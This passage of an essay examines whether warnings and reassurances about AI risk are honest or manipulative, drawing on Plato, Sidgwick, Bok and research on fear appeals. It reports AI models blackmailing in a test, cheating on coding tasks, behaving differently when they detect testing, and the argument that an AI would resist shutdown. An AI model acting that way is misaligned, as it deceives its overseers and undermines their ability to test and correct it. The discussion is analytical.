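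Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, and nobody could have predicted that the result would be a species that loves ice cream. They say training will likewise produce AI systems with preferences nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns, while AI training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

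Barnett and colleagues also object to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its aims because its makers trained it to sound friendly. They reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They conclude that a theory that can explain both good and bad behaviour after the event is closer to theology than to science.

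Barnett and colleagues overstate the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory cannot be tested, because they also cite evidence against it. The book's online appendix lists misbehaviour that the theory is supposed to predict, such as blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues say these are typically human failings and so count against the idea that AI has alien motives. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not say beforehand which findings would prove them wrong. A commenter on the essay replied that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so part of the case has to rest on logic. That is reasonable, but it means that a sceptic who asks for proof cannot have it yet.

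The two sides also disagree about whether AI engineers can learn from mistakes. Cars and aircraft became safer as companies built them, watched them fail and improved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this stops working once a system is strong enough to kill everyone, so the final version has to be right the first time. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems can sometimes resist control but cannot take over. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world.

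Their optimism depends on developers being able to see the faults. Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, said in an interview that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" (quoted in Mills 2026, *Scoop*). If models behave better during tests, passing a test is weaker evidence that they lack faults. Specialists can investigate how often that happens, so the disagreement is at least partly empirical.

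Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about the book, they have refuted only a near-certain prediction of doom, which someone who puts the chance at 10% never made.

### Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's response

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic describes "a striking leap" over its previous best model and gives this as its reason for deciding against a general release. According to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*, the company had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in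 their own software.

Altman called this fear-based marketing. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and were about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. Altman also suggested that fear was a convenient justification for people who wanted to keep AI in a few hands. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its partners, although a company can also win customers by giving its product away.

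On 30 April Altman announced that OpenAI's own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would go first to "critical cyber defenders". The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes three levels of access, with the least restricted reserved for approved defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's scheme was broader than Anthropic's, which covered about 40 organisations, but it rested on the same concern about misuse. Altman looks inconsistent, especially since he had signed warnings about extinction himself, as Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* points out. But he had also said in the interview that some very dangerous models would need to be released differently.

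OpenAI's decision does not show that Anthropic was sincere. Perhaps OpenAI came to share the worry, or perhaps it saw that exclusivity helps sales. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell, are more informative. The institute ran both companies' models against a simulated corporate network that took 32 steps to break into. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. Ten runs are too few to rank the models, but the results support Anthropic's claim that its model could help attackers. The tests did not measure whether AI could cause extinction, which would require far more than breaking into a network.

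Restricting access had commercial attractions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders may use the best tools. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, and WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Anthropic had said in the spring that it eventually wanted people to be able to use such models safely at scale. The release therefore doesn't prove that the April warning was empty, though a critic could read it that way.

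Anthropic's response to government restrictions on its new models is the best evidence that commercial interest affects how a company describes danger. Within days of the models' release, the American government restricted access to them on national security grounds. According to InternetUA's *Відповідь Mythos* (2026), Anthropic responded that the models had shown nothing extraordinary and were on a level with other developers' leading models. This could be consistent with what it said about Mythos in April, because it was then comparing Mythos with its own earlier model, and rivals had since had two months to catch up. Still, Anthropic stressed exceptional power when that supported its own decision to restrict access, and stressed how ordinary its models were once the government restricted them.

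The June restrictions also suggest that a frightening reputation can hurt a company's business. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that Anthropic was fighting export controls that stopped it from serving foreign nationals, while OpenAI went ahead with an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored slightly higher on a test of reproducing known software flaws (85.6% against 83.8% for Mythos 5). Axios could not establish why the government treated the companies differently, so Anthropic's warnings may not have been the reason.

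### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 with a post on X that had drawn more than 115 million views by the next day. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of the post. Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

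If that is accurate, the dishonesty is the opposite of what the critics allege, and it matches what Leahy and Gabe complained about in 2023. But Coxon named nobody, so outsiders cannot check his claim. He also qualifies it in his post, where he writes that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in how much is at stake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (giving AI systems the aims their makers intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's, at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He also said that the risk from present models was low and that he feared what might come if AI systems improved themselves. Many people who saw the headline figure probably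 missed that qualification.

Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, called apocalyptic claims a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation. She described anxious messages from readers, some of whom couldn't understand why an industry would make such claims about itself. She also noted reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for as little as six weeks.

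Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees' shares vested after six, so he left with none, and said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds equity in OpenAI, which could rise in value if investors take his post as a sign of AI's power. But someone trying to raise the value of his shares would not normally accuse the company of irresponsibility and suggest that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary. His resignation is strong evidence that he means what he says.

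Coxon's resignation is much weaker evidence that he is right about the danger than that he is sincere. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener starts out thinking that Coxon is as likely to be sincere as not, and that a sincere researcher is ten times as likely as an insincere one to give up shares as he did. The resignation then raises the listener's estimate that he is sincere from 50% to about 91%. Suppose the same listener puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, and thinks researchers are one and a half times as likely to become convinced of the danger if it is real. Even if the listener is certain that Coxon is sincere, his conviction raises the estimated chance of danger only to about 14%. Thousands of people work on AI, so a few would probably become alarmed and leave even if the danger were small, and the public hears much less about colleagues who saw the same things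 and stayed calm.

Coxon also revealed no hidden fact that would settle the matter. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but worried that companies under pressure might cut corners later. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

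Hubinger's reply is harder to explain as marketing. He kept his job, so he made no comparable sacrifice, and his words do advertise the power of future AI. But if the company wants to frighten people into seeing it as the only safe developer, its head of alignment research should not be telling them that it has no plan.

### Conduct, motive and truth

Many critics ask why anyone who believed such a warning would keep building AI. Salon (2024) put the question to Jaan Tallinn, an investor who warns that the race could kill everyone but provided $25 million for Anthropic and led a $124 million funding round for it. Coxon's post gives the answer he heard at the company. Its staff think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first despite the risk. If they think the chance of catastrophe is 20% without them and 15% with them, they can build AI and fear it without contradiction.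 Coxon calls this a "hubristic gamble". The belief is also convenient for people whose salaries depend on it, and by joining the race they may have made it faster, but none of this makes them insincere.

The sales-pitch theory is weakest at explaining warnings from people who have no AI product to sell. The Algorithmic Bridge's *A non cynical reading of AI risk* asked in 2023 why academics signed the extinction statement if everything was about business, and why Altman had talked about superintelligence before OpenAI existed. Ball mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger in 2014, long before companies were advertising chatbots. Companies may have exploited the idea later, but they didn't invent it to sell products. A tenured professor gains little by predicting extinction, but campaign groups need donations and authors want readers, so their claims need checking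 too.

As with Amodei and Huang, a speaker's motive does not settle whether a claim is true, but it matters when listeners have only the speaker's word. If the head of an AI company says a secret model is too dangerous to release, the company's interest is a good reason to wait for an independent test. If the same person argues that a capable system would resist being switched off because it could not otherwise finish its task, listeners can examine the reasoning for themselves. The same applies to reassurance from Ng and the founders of Mechanize.

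## When a frightening message is dishonest or manipulative

The phrase "noble lie" comes from Plato, but most people who use it today leave out his conditions. In Book 3 of *The Republic*, Socrates compares a lie to a medicine that only physicians should handle. He says rulers may lie to enemies or to their own citizens for the public good, but "nobody else should meddle with anything of the kind".

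The famous lie comes near the end of the book. Socrates wants the citizens of an ideal city to believe that they grew up under the ground, the earth is their mother and they are all siblings. In the story, a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers who help them, and iron or bronze into farmers and craftsmen. Golden parents sometimes have a bronze child, and the rulers must then send that child, without pity, to work among the farmers.

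The rulers who tell this story know it is false, but they tell it for the city's benefit and have the authority to decide whether to tell it. *The Noble Lie* (2007), a chapter in a Cambridge companion to Plato's dialogue, defends the translation "lie" over softer ones such as "fiction", and explains that citizens who believed the story would care more for the city and each other. According to McDavid (2025), in *The Noble Lie*, only rulers may tell it because Plato's rulers are philosophers who love the truth and so can use falsehood for good ends.

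A campaigner who knowingly exaggerates the danger of AI for the public's good meets the first two conditions but not the third. Plato would not have allowed a private person to tell such a lie. A government minister who falsely reassures people does hold office, but has not had the decades of training that Plato requires of rulers before he trusts them.

Many readers think Plato meant the noble lie for people who could not follow the real argument. Barney (2022), in *The Ethics and Politics of the 'Noble Lie'*, quotes the political theorist Danielle Allen, who says the lie makes citizens act as they would if they could grasp the truth about justice. A campaigner could similarly defend a frightening slogan about AI by saying it gets people to support the laws they would support if they followed the full argument. Barney thinks this reading of Plato is wrong, because Socrates says he will try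 to persuade the rulers and soldiers first, and the god's most important command is addressed to the rulers, who will be tempted to favour their own children. The AI equivalent would be a story that restrained the heads of AI companies.

Barney classes the tale with the lies Plato allows people to tell a friend who is about to do something bad out of "madness or folly". Anyone who tells such a lie has decided that the friend's judgement has failed. That is a lot to assume about a public that may simply have found one step of the argument too weak.

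Plato was also wary of frightening people. Earlier in Book 3, Socrates wants to cut Homer's terrifying descriptions of the underworld because soldiers who fear death will not be brave, though he allows that such stories might have some use. Yet he ends his own tale with a threat to make people obey a hard command: an oracle says the city will be destroyed if it has a guardian of iron or bronze.

### Sidgwick's defence of secrecy

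Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, so they cannot rule out a beneficial lie in advance. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick distinguished two kinds of exception to honesty. Some could be public rules. For example, anyone asked how he voted in a secret ballot could lie, because if people stopped believing such answers, votes would only be more secret. Other exceptions are harmless only if few people make them, just as one traveller can cross a bridge that would collapse under an army.

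Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, though he thought such cases must be very rare. He added that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret, and admitted that all this was paradoxical. If everyone accepted that people may lie when it seems useful, the feeling against lying would fade. Concealment also damages the liar's habit of telling the truth. Letting people choose to stay unmarried is different, because the wish to marry does not depend on moral opinion and will keep the population up. Sidgwick also suspected that when a profession relaxes a moral rule for itself, it usually does so for its members' convenience and not for the good of the community.

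Exaggerating the danger of AI is like crossing the bridge. Exaggeration works because audiences generally expect experts to say what they believe. If fifty groups warn the public about AI, each can reason that its own exaggeration will barely affect that trust, but so can the other forty-nine. Sidgwick's defence is available only to someone who can be confident that few others will do the same. Campaigners who share findings on which messages work best can hardly be confident of that.

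The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Under it, a few people know the real reasons for the rules and manage everyone else, who could not accept the arrangement if they understood it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), arguing that anyone who judges acts by their results has to accept that secrecy sometimes affects what is right.

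Singer had already applied the idea to campaigning. In a 2002 passage reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he considers the objection that people will give less to the poor if moralists demand too much of them. If that is true, he says, "we ought to advocate a less demanding morality." Someone who wants a worldwide halt to AI but publicly asks only for audits could use the same reasoning. It applies to what a campaigner asks for, and justifying invented or exaggerated facts would take a further argument.

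Even the milder form of concealment makes people less trusting. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, notes that Singer came to recommend giving roughly 10% of one's income without explaining why he had stopped asking for much more. Caplan suspects that Singer was hiding what utilitarianism really requires. Caplan may be wrong, but Singer has defended concealment in print, which makes it hard for readers to take his moderate statements at face value. If an AI safety group defended exaggeration, people would find it just as hard to trust its accurate warnings.

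### The publicity test

In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok suggested that people who think their lie is justified should imagine defending it publicly to reasonable people, including those they mean to deceive. Liars usually consult only themselves or people who share their aims, so they overrate the benefits and overlook the harms. Bok thought a lie needs a justification from the start, but keeping a secret often does not.

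The publicity test applies the same idea to methods of persuasion. A method passes if the speaker could disclose it to the audience without losing its effect or its justification. A charity can admit that it chose a photograph because it upsets people, and the photograph will probably still upset them. If the charity staged the photograph, admitting this would remove both the effect and the justification. The test doesn't require a speaker to disclose every detail, just as a town can vote to use unmarked police cars without telling drivers which cars they are.

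Philosophers disagree about whether morality requires this kind of openness. Brad Hooker defends the requirement in *Publicity in morality*, a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, and notes that John Rawls traced it back to Immanuel Kant. But Brian Kogelmann reports in *Secret Government* (2021) that he tried to use Williams's work to justify a complete ban on false rationales from public officials, and concluded that none of the arguments succeeded. Failing the publicity test is therefore better treated as a warning sign than as proof of wrongdoing. A speaker whose method works only while the audience doesn't understand it is probably relying on a mistake by the audience.

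### Lying, misleading and withholding

On the usual philosophical definition, a person lies when they say something they believe is false, intending the listener to believe it. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely but says it is certain has therefore lied, even if disaster follows.

To mislead people is to cause them to believe something false without saying anything you believe to be false. The philosopher Jennifer Saul discusses a story in which Saint Athanasius's persecutors met him without recognising him and asked where Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away." Saul argues that misleading people is in itself no better than lying to them. Others think lying is worse, because misled listeners draw the false conclusion themselves. Withholding information can also mislead listeners when they would expect to be told it.

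It is easy to mislead people with accurate figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in AI, in which 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If a campaigner quoted only the first figure and an AI company only the second, both would be telling the truth, but their audiences would come away with opposite ideas of what experts think. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements, which is consistent because a researcher can take a danger seriously and still think other people exaggerate it.

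### Manipulation and fitting fear

The philosopher Robert Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with a right setting for the situation. A manipulator moves someone else's lever away from the setting the manipulator thinks is right. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago makes Othello jealous even though Iago knows that Othello's wife is faithful. By this account, a campaigner who is terrified of AI and tries to make others equally terrified may be mistaken but is not manipulating anyone.

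Other philosophers think people are manipulative when they use whatever works, without caring whether it gives the audience a good reason. By this stricter standard, a campaigner who tests forty true statements and broadcasts the most alarming could be manipulating people, even if the campaigner believes all forty. But if the campaigner drops alarming statements that give a false picture and keeps the clearest of the rest, the testing is no more manipulative than an editor asking readers which paragraph confused them.

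Both accounts need some idea of how much fear is right. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is good to feel it. A cruel joke can be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh. A climber's fear on a narrow ledge is fitting, but it may make a fall more likely. Fear can also be useful without being fitting. Parents who tell a small child that a monster lives in the river may produce about the right amount of fear, but the child is afraid of a monster rather than the current.

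Fear is fitting when it is proportionate to the danger that the evidence supports. Appealing to fitting fear need not bypass anyone's judgement. When a doctor describes what an untreated infection could do, the patient may become frightened and grasp for the first time a reason to get treated that they already had. A patient who heard the same facts and felt nothing would probably have understood them less well.

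A speaker can check whether a frightening message is manipulative by asking whether the audience would still be as afraid if they knew more. A patient who is warned about an infection and looks it up should find the fear was about right. A parent who hears about one teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot may be less afraid after learning how many teenagers use chatbots safely. If the campaigner expected this and left out the numbers for that reason, the appeal was manipulative even though the story was true.

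### Four messages

A speaker can apply three tests to any warning or reassurance. Does the speaker believe the claim at the strength stated? Is the fear, or the lack of it, in proportion to the evidence? Would the method survive disclosure? Applied to four messages about AI, they give these results:

| Message | Believed as stated? | Fear in proportion? | Survives disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Many AI researchers think this could kill everyone, and here is why" | Yes, from a sincere speaker | Yes, if the reasons include the uncertainties | Yes |
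| "AI will kill your children by 2030", from someone who puts the chance at 10% | No | Too much, if listeners take it literally | No |
| A campaign about jobs, whose organisers mainly want to stop superintelligence | Yes, if its claims about jobs are accurate | Depends on the evidence about jobs | Disputed |
| "There is nothing to fear", from someone who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% | No | Too little | No |

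The researchers' warning is the easiest to defend, mainly because it comes with reasons that listeners can examine. A sceptic could still object that listeners may take "many" to mean "most" and that the speaker has left out the experts who disagree. A speaker who knows that listeners will hear "most" should mention the disagreement.

Someone who announces that AI will kill your children by 2030, but puts the chance at 10%, is saying something they believe is probably false. If they want the audience to believe it for the public's good, it is a noble lie in the modern sense. One defence is that everyone recognises a slogan as an exaggeration. That would excuse the speaker only if listeners do hear it that way, and then it would frighten them less than if they took it literally. Another defence is that the speaker means this will happen unless people act, in which case the speaker should say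 so and should believe it.

Exaggeration could correct for distrust if all listeners discounted alarming claims by the same amount. Suppose a speaker thinks the chance of disaster is 10%, and listeners divide every alarming claim by ten. If the speaker honestly says 10%, they will believe 1%, but if the speaker says disaster is certain, they will believe 10%. In practice, people discount claims by different amounts, so the most trusting listeners would be the most deceived. And if listeners learned that warnings were routinely ten times too strong, they would have good reason to discount honest ones as well.

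The reassurance is also a lie, and in practice it may mislead people more than the slogan does, even though zero is closer than 100% to the 10% chance the speaker believes in. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and someone who thinks it is certain would both have reason to want AI companies to test their systems, while someone who thinks there is no chance would not. The slogan does more harm to other decisions. A parent who believed it might stop saving for a child's education or think violence was justified, though a 10% chance would support neither.

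The best defence of false reassurance is Plato's example of lying to a friend who has gone mad. This defence might apply to someone about to do something desperate, and many people would forgive a parent for telling a frightened seven-year-old there is nothing to worry about. It is much harder to apply to adults who are deciding how to vote.

The jobs campaign divides people most. Its organisers may sincerely believe everything they say about employment, and people do not usually owe each other a full list of their motives. A bicycle shop can support a new cycle lane on safety grounds without dwelling on its profits. But people who join a campaign trust its organisers to decide what it will do next, and the organisers' main aim affects those decisions. Rawls allowed citizens to offer reasons they do not themselves rely on, provided they are open about doing so. By that standard, the organisers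 may use the jobs argument with people who care about jobs, but should not hide that their own main concern is superintelligence.

A utilitarian who agreed with Sidgwick might approve of the concealment if it produced better laws and stayed secret. The dispute is partly about what the organisers would do if their two aims conflicted. For example, a company might offer to guarantee its workers' jobs in return for faster development of superintelligence. If the organisers would reject the offer but most of their members would accept it, the members have good reason to feel deceived.

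### What is proportionate when experts disagree

The tests are easiest to apply when speakers privately believe something quite different from what they say, and harder when they are sincere. Field mentions that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at effectively zero. If each tries to make the public as afraid as his own estimate warrants, neither is lying or, by Noggle's account, manipulating anyone, even though at least one of them is encouraging a level of fear that doesn't match the danger.

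Surveys don't narrow the range of estimates much. Field reports that about 40% of respondents in the largest survey of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. The research group AI Impacts ran that survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The median estimate for human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 5%. Another group of respondents was asked only about this happening because people failed to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the difference suggests how rough these estimates are.

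Field's own survey has clear limits. About 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that Field took part in. Both surveys also predate the AI agents that prompted the warnings of September 2026, and Field acknowledges that results only a few years old may no longer hold.

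There are several reasonable ways to average differing estimates into a fair figure. Suppose one informed person says 90% and another says 0.38%, the figure that a group of skilled forecasters gave in 2023. The ordinary average is about 45%. Averaging the odds instead, by multiplying 9 to 1 by roughly 0.0038 to 1 and taking the square root, gives about 16%. A campaigner who quotes either number as what the experts believe is hiding a choice of method that most listeners would not notice.

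People's fear does not need to match a probability exactly, however. Most people would be badly frightened to hear that an operation had a 10% chance of killing them, and not much calmer if the figure were 5%. The forecasters' 0.38% for the period up to 2100, spread evenly over about 77 years, gives each person roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying this way in any year. That is less than half an American's yearly chance of dying on the roads, which has recently been about 1 in 8,500. The 3% that AI experts gave in the same study comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year, roughly three times the risk on the roads. A 10% chance within ten years comes to about 1 in 100 a year, or 85 times that risk.

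These comparisons cover only an individual's own death, not everyone dying at once. Someone who accepted 0.38% could reasonably drive to work without thinking about AI and still want governments to take the risk very seriously. So concern about policy is reasonable across most of the range of expert estimates, while constant personal dread is reasonable only in the upper part and complete indifference only at the very bottom.

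A workable limit, then, is that campaigners should try to evoke only feelings that would still make sense if their own estimate turned out to be at the high end of the range. A speaker who thinks doom is 90% likely can say so, but a campaign designed to make viewers feel they are about to die would make sense only if that estimate were already settled.

Someone at 90% may reply that the sceptics' disagreement counts for little because they have not studied the problem. Field's survey provides some evidence for this. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or well. It refers to the idea that nearly any aim gives an AI system a reason to stay switched on. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field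 suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research rather than rejection of it.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read about the dangers. Field had participants read a short passage, chosen at random, from one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear change in their views. This result does not support the hope that sceptics would change their minds if they read the arguments, though a short passage is not a fair test of a whole field of research.

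Industries sometimes pay for expert disagreement, as the tobacco industry did with some of the doubt about smoking. If campaigners have evidence that AI companies are doing the same, they should publish it. But some sceptics are not being paid to doubt the risk, and their disagreement is still a reason for restraint.

### Schneider's double bind

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the temptation to leave out such doubts. He said that scientists were bound to tell the whole truth, with all its caveats, but were also human beings who wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. For that they needed public support, and so media coverage. They therefore had to "offer up scary scenarios", he said, and make simplified, dramatic statements with little mention of their doubts. He said that no formula could solve this "double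 ethical bind", and that each scientist had to decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest", which he hoped meant being both.

Critics have often quoted the passage without its last sentence, so that it reads as permission to deceive. Schneider objected strongly to this and said he did not believe the end justified such means. In context, he was describing the pressure on any scientist who has ten seconds on television to explain a subject that needs an hour.

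But the last sentence does not fully resolve the difficulty. A scary scenario can pass all three tests if the scientist says how likely it is. Making little mention of doubts is harder to defend, because people expect a scientist to mention serious ones. The word "balance" is also unfortunate, because it suggests that a speaker may give up some honesty for a large enough gain. Simplifying need not involve that. A speaker can leave out the details of how an AI system is trained without changing the claim, but leaving out that an estimate is a guess makes the claim sound more certain than it is.

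Schneider later recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, with longer articles and books for anyone who wanted the full account. Doctors do something similar when they say, "This might be serious, and we need to find out quickly." From that short sentence, the patient learns that the doctor is worried but not yet sure. A message like this may persuade fewer people than a firm prediction would, and then the speaker has to choose between being honest and being more persuasive.

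### Consent to a policy whose grounds are hidden

In a democracy, the people who bear the burdens of a policy are supposed to have some say in whether it is worthwhile. Suppose a campaign persuades voters to limit the size of data centres in order to protect jobs, when its organisers want the limit in order to slow down superintelligence. The voters have weighed the limit's drawbacks against the jobs, but have not considered whether they would accept slower medical research in return for a lower risk of extinction, so they have hardly agreed to that trade. If employment recovers and voters want to repeal the law, the organisers will have to defend it for a reason they never gave.

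Kant's principle of publicity is the classic form of this objection. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if those responsible could not make its guiding principle public. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible meanings of "public", from everyone being able to know the principle to people actively and critically debating it. The entry calls the debate version more appealing but probably not what Kant meant.

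Defenders of indirect campaigns reply that voters rarely know the reasons for the policies they support. Few people who want the government to license medicines could explain how a clinical trial works. A union member may vote as the union recommends without reading the bill. If valid consent required understanding the real reasons for a law, hardly any law would have it. It therefore seems unfair to hold AI campaigners to a standard that almost nobody else meets.

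This reply works well for a voter who supports an AI law because a trusted scientist says the danger is real. The voter has not checked the reasoning, but the scientist has published it, so opponents, journalists and other scientists can check it and point out any flaws. The reply does not defend a speaker who says AI "will" kill people but thinks the chance is 10%. Voters who trust a speaker depend on that speaker to say what he or she believes, and the more they depend on this, the more a lie takes the decision away from them.

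The jobs campaign again falls in between, particularly if its website mentions superintelligence and its advertisements never do. Anyone could quickly find out the organisers' main aim, so the campaign meets the weakest standard of publicity. It fails the most demanding one, because voters could decide on the law without hearing any argument about superintelligence. That standard would require the organisers to tell voters both aims before the vote, even if doing so made the law less likely to pass.

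## What fear does in health and climate campaigns

A campaigner who would accept some dishonesty to get a good law passed must believe that fear will help. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the early 1950s, mostly about health. Few of their experiments resemble a campaign about AI, but they show when frightened people act and when they ignore the message.

### The extended parallel process model

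In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three ways people defend themselves against a message that makes them anxious. As *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts, they may stop paying attention, turn on the speaker and reject the argument, or avoid the subject by forgetting it or playing down the threat. Yet other frightening messages persuade people. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both results. In the model, a person who meets a warning goes through these steps:

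1. They judge the threat by asking how severe it is and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge efficacy. This has two parts: whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If efficacy seems high, they deal with the danger by doing what the message recommends. Witte called this danger control.
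4. If efficacy seems low, they deal with the fear instead, by denial, avoidance or anger at the speaker. Witte called this fear control.

Suppose a woman of 50 who has smoked since school sees an advertisement about lung cancer. She knows the disease is often fatal, and her cough makes her think she could get it. The advertisement says that stopping now would greatly reduce her risk, and gives the number of a free clinic that has helped people who smoked as much as she does. She can reduce her fear by reducing the danger, so she rings the clinic.

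Now suppose the advertisement ends with a picture of a tumour, and she has already failed to quit four times. She is just as frightened but sees no way to make herself safer. She can still feel better by changing the channel, remembering an uncle who smoked until he was 90, or deciding that health officials are bullies. According to the model, a more horrifying picture would make her more likely to change the channel in this case, but more likely to ring the clinic in the first.

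### The largest review of the experiments

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one, or with none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening messages moved people in the intended direction by *d* = 0.29, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At that size, a random person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

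The effect varied with the message and with what it asked people to do:

| Comparison | Effect (*d*) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Message said the response would work or that people could do it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Message said neither | 0.21 | 154 |
| Message recommended a one-off action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 82 |
| Message recommended a repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 | 166 |
| Highly frightening message compared with a moderately frightening one | −0.05 | 21 |

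Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average. They also found no benefit from making a moderately frightening message more frightening, though this result comes from only 21 samples and has a wide margin of error.

Results vary widely around these averages. An anti-smoking experiment by Wong and Cappella almost exactly matched the predictions of Witte's model. The threat raised smokers' intentions to quit when the message was strong on efficacy (*d* = 0.81) and made no difference when it was weak (−0.01). But in Wurtele and Maddux's exercise study, the frightening message worked best without an efficacy statement (1.42) and had a slightly negative effect when it told people they were able to exercise (−0.11). Each of those figures comes from 40 people, so chance may explain much of the difference.

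Trippenbach and colleagues expect talk of extinction to fail partly because reminders of death make people defensive, as terror management theory holds. The review by Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested three predictions from that theory and found support for none of them. Messages that used the word "death" had a smaller effect on the day people saw them (0.16, against 0.34 for other messages), but the effect was still positive, and the margins of error just overlap. These results suggest that mentioning death may weaken a message without making it useless. However, the messages concerned the audience's own deaths, from causes such as smoking and drunk driving, rather than extinction.

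A 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer, from the same collection, suggests that persuasion is a poor measure of success. Warnings about marijuana had no clear effect on the intentions of users or non-users, but a warning about a drug the researchers had invented produced one of the largest effects in the collection (1.66). People presumably had no experience of their own, or stories from friends, to weigh against the warning. Most people are in the same position with superintelligence, so a frightening message about it might persuade them whether or not the message was accurate.

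### What efficacy adds

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked at the two parts of efficacy separately. Counting only intentions and behaviour, they found an average effect of 0.31 across 158 comparisons. Messages that said the recommended action works, for example that condoms prevent HIV infection, had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't. Telling people they were able to take the action made no difference (0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without).

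This result is useful but tentative. Only one study in the collection varied the two kinds of statement independently, so the result comes mostly from comparing studies on different topics. The finding about one-off actions is also tentative, because a vaccination differs from an exercise programme in many ways besides how often a person has to do it.

### The case against fear without efficacy

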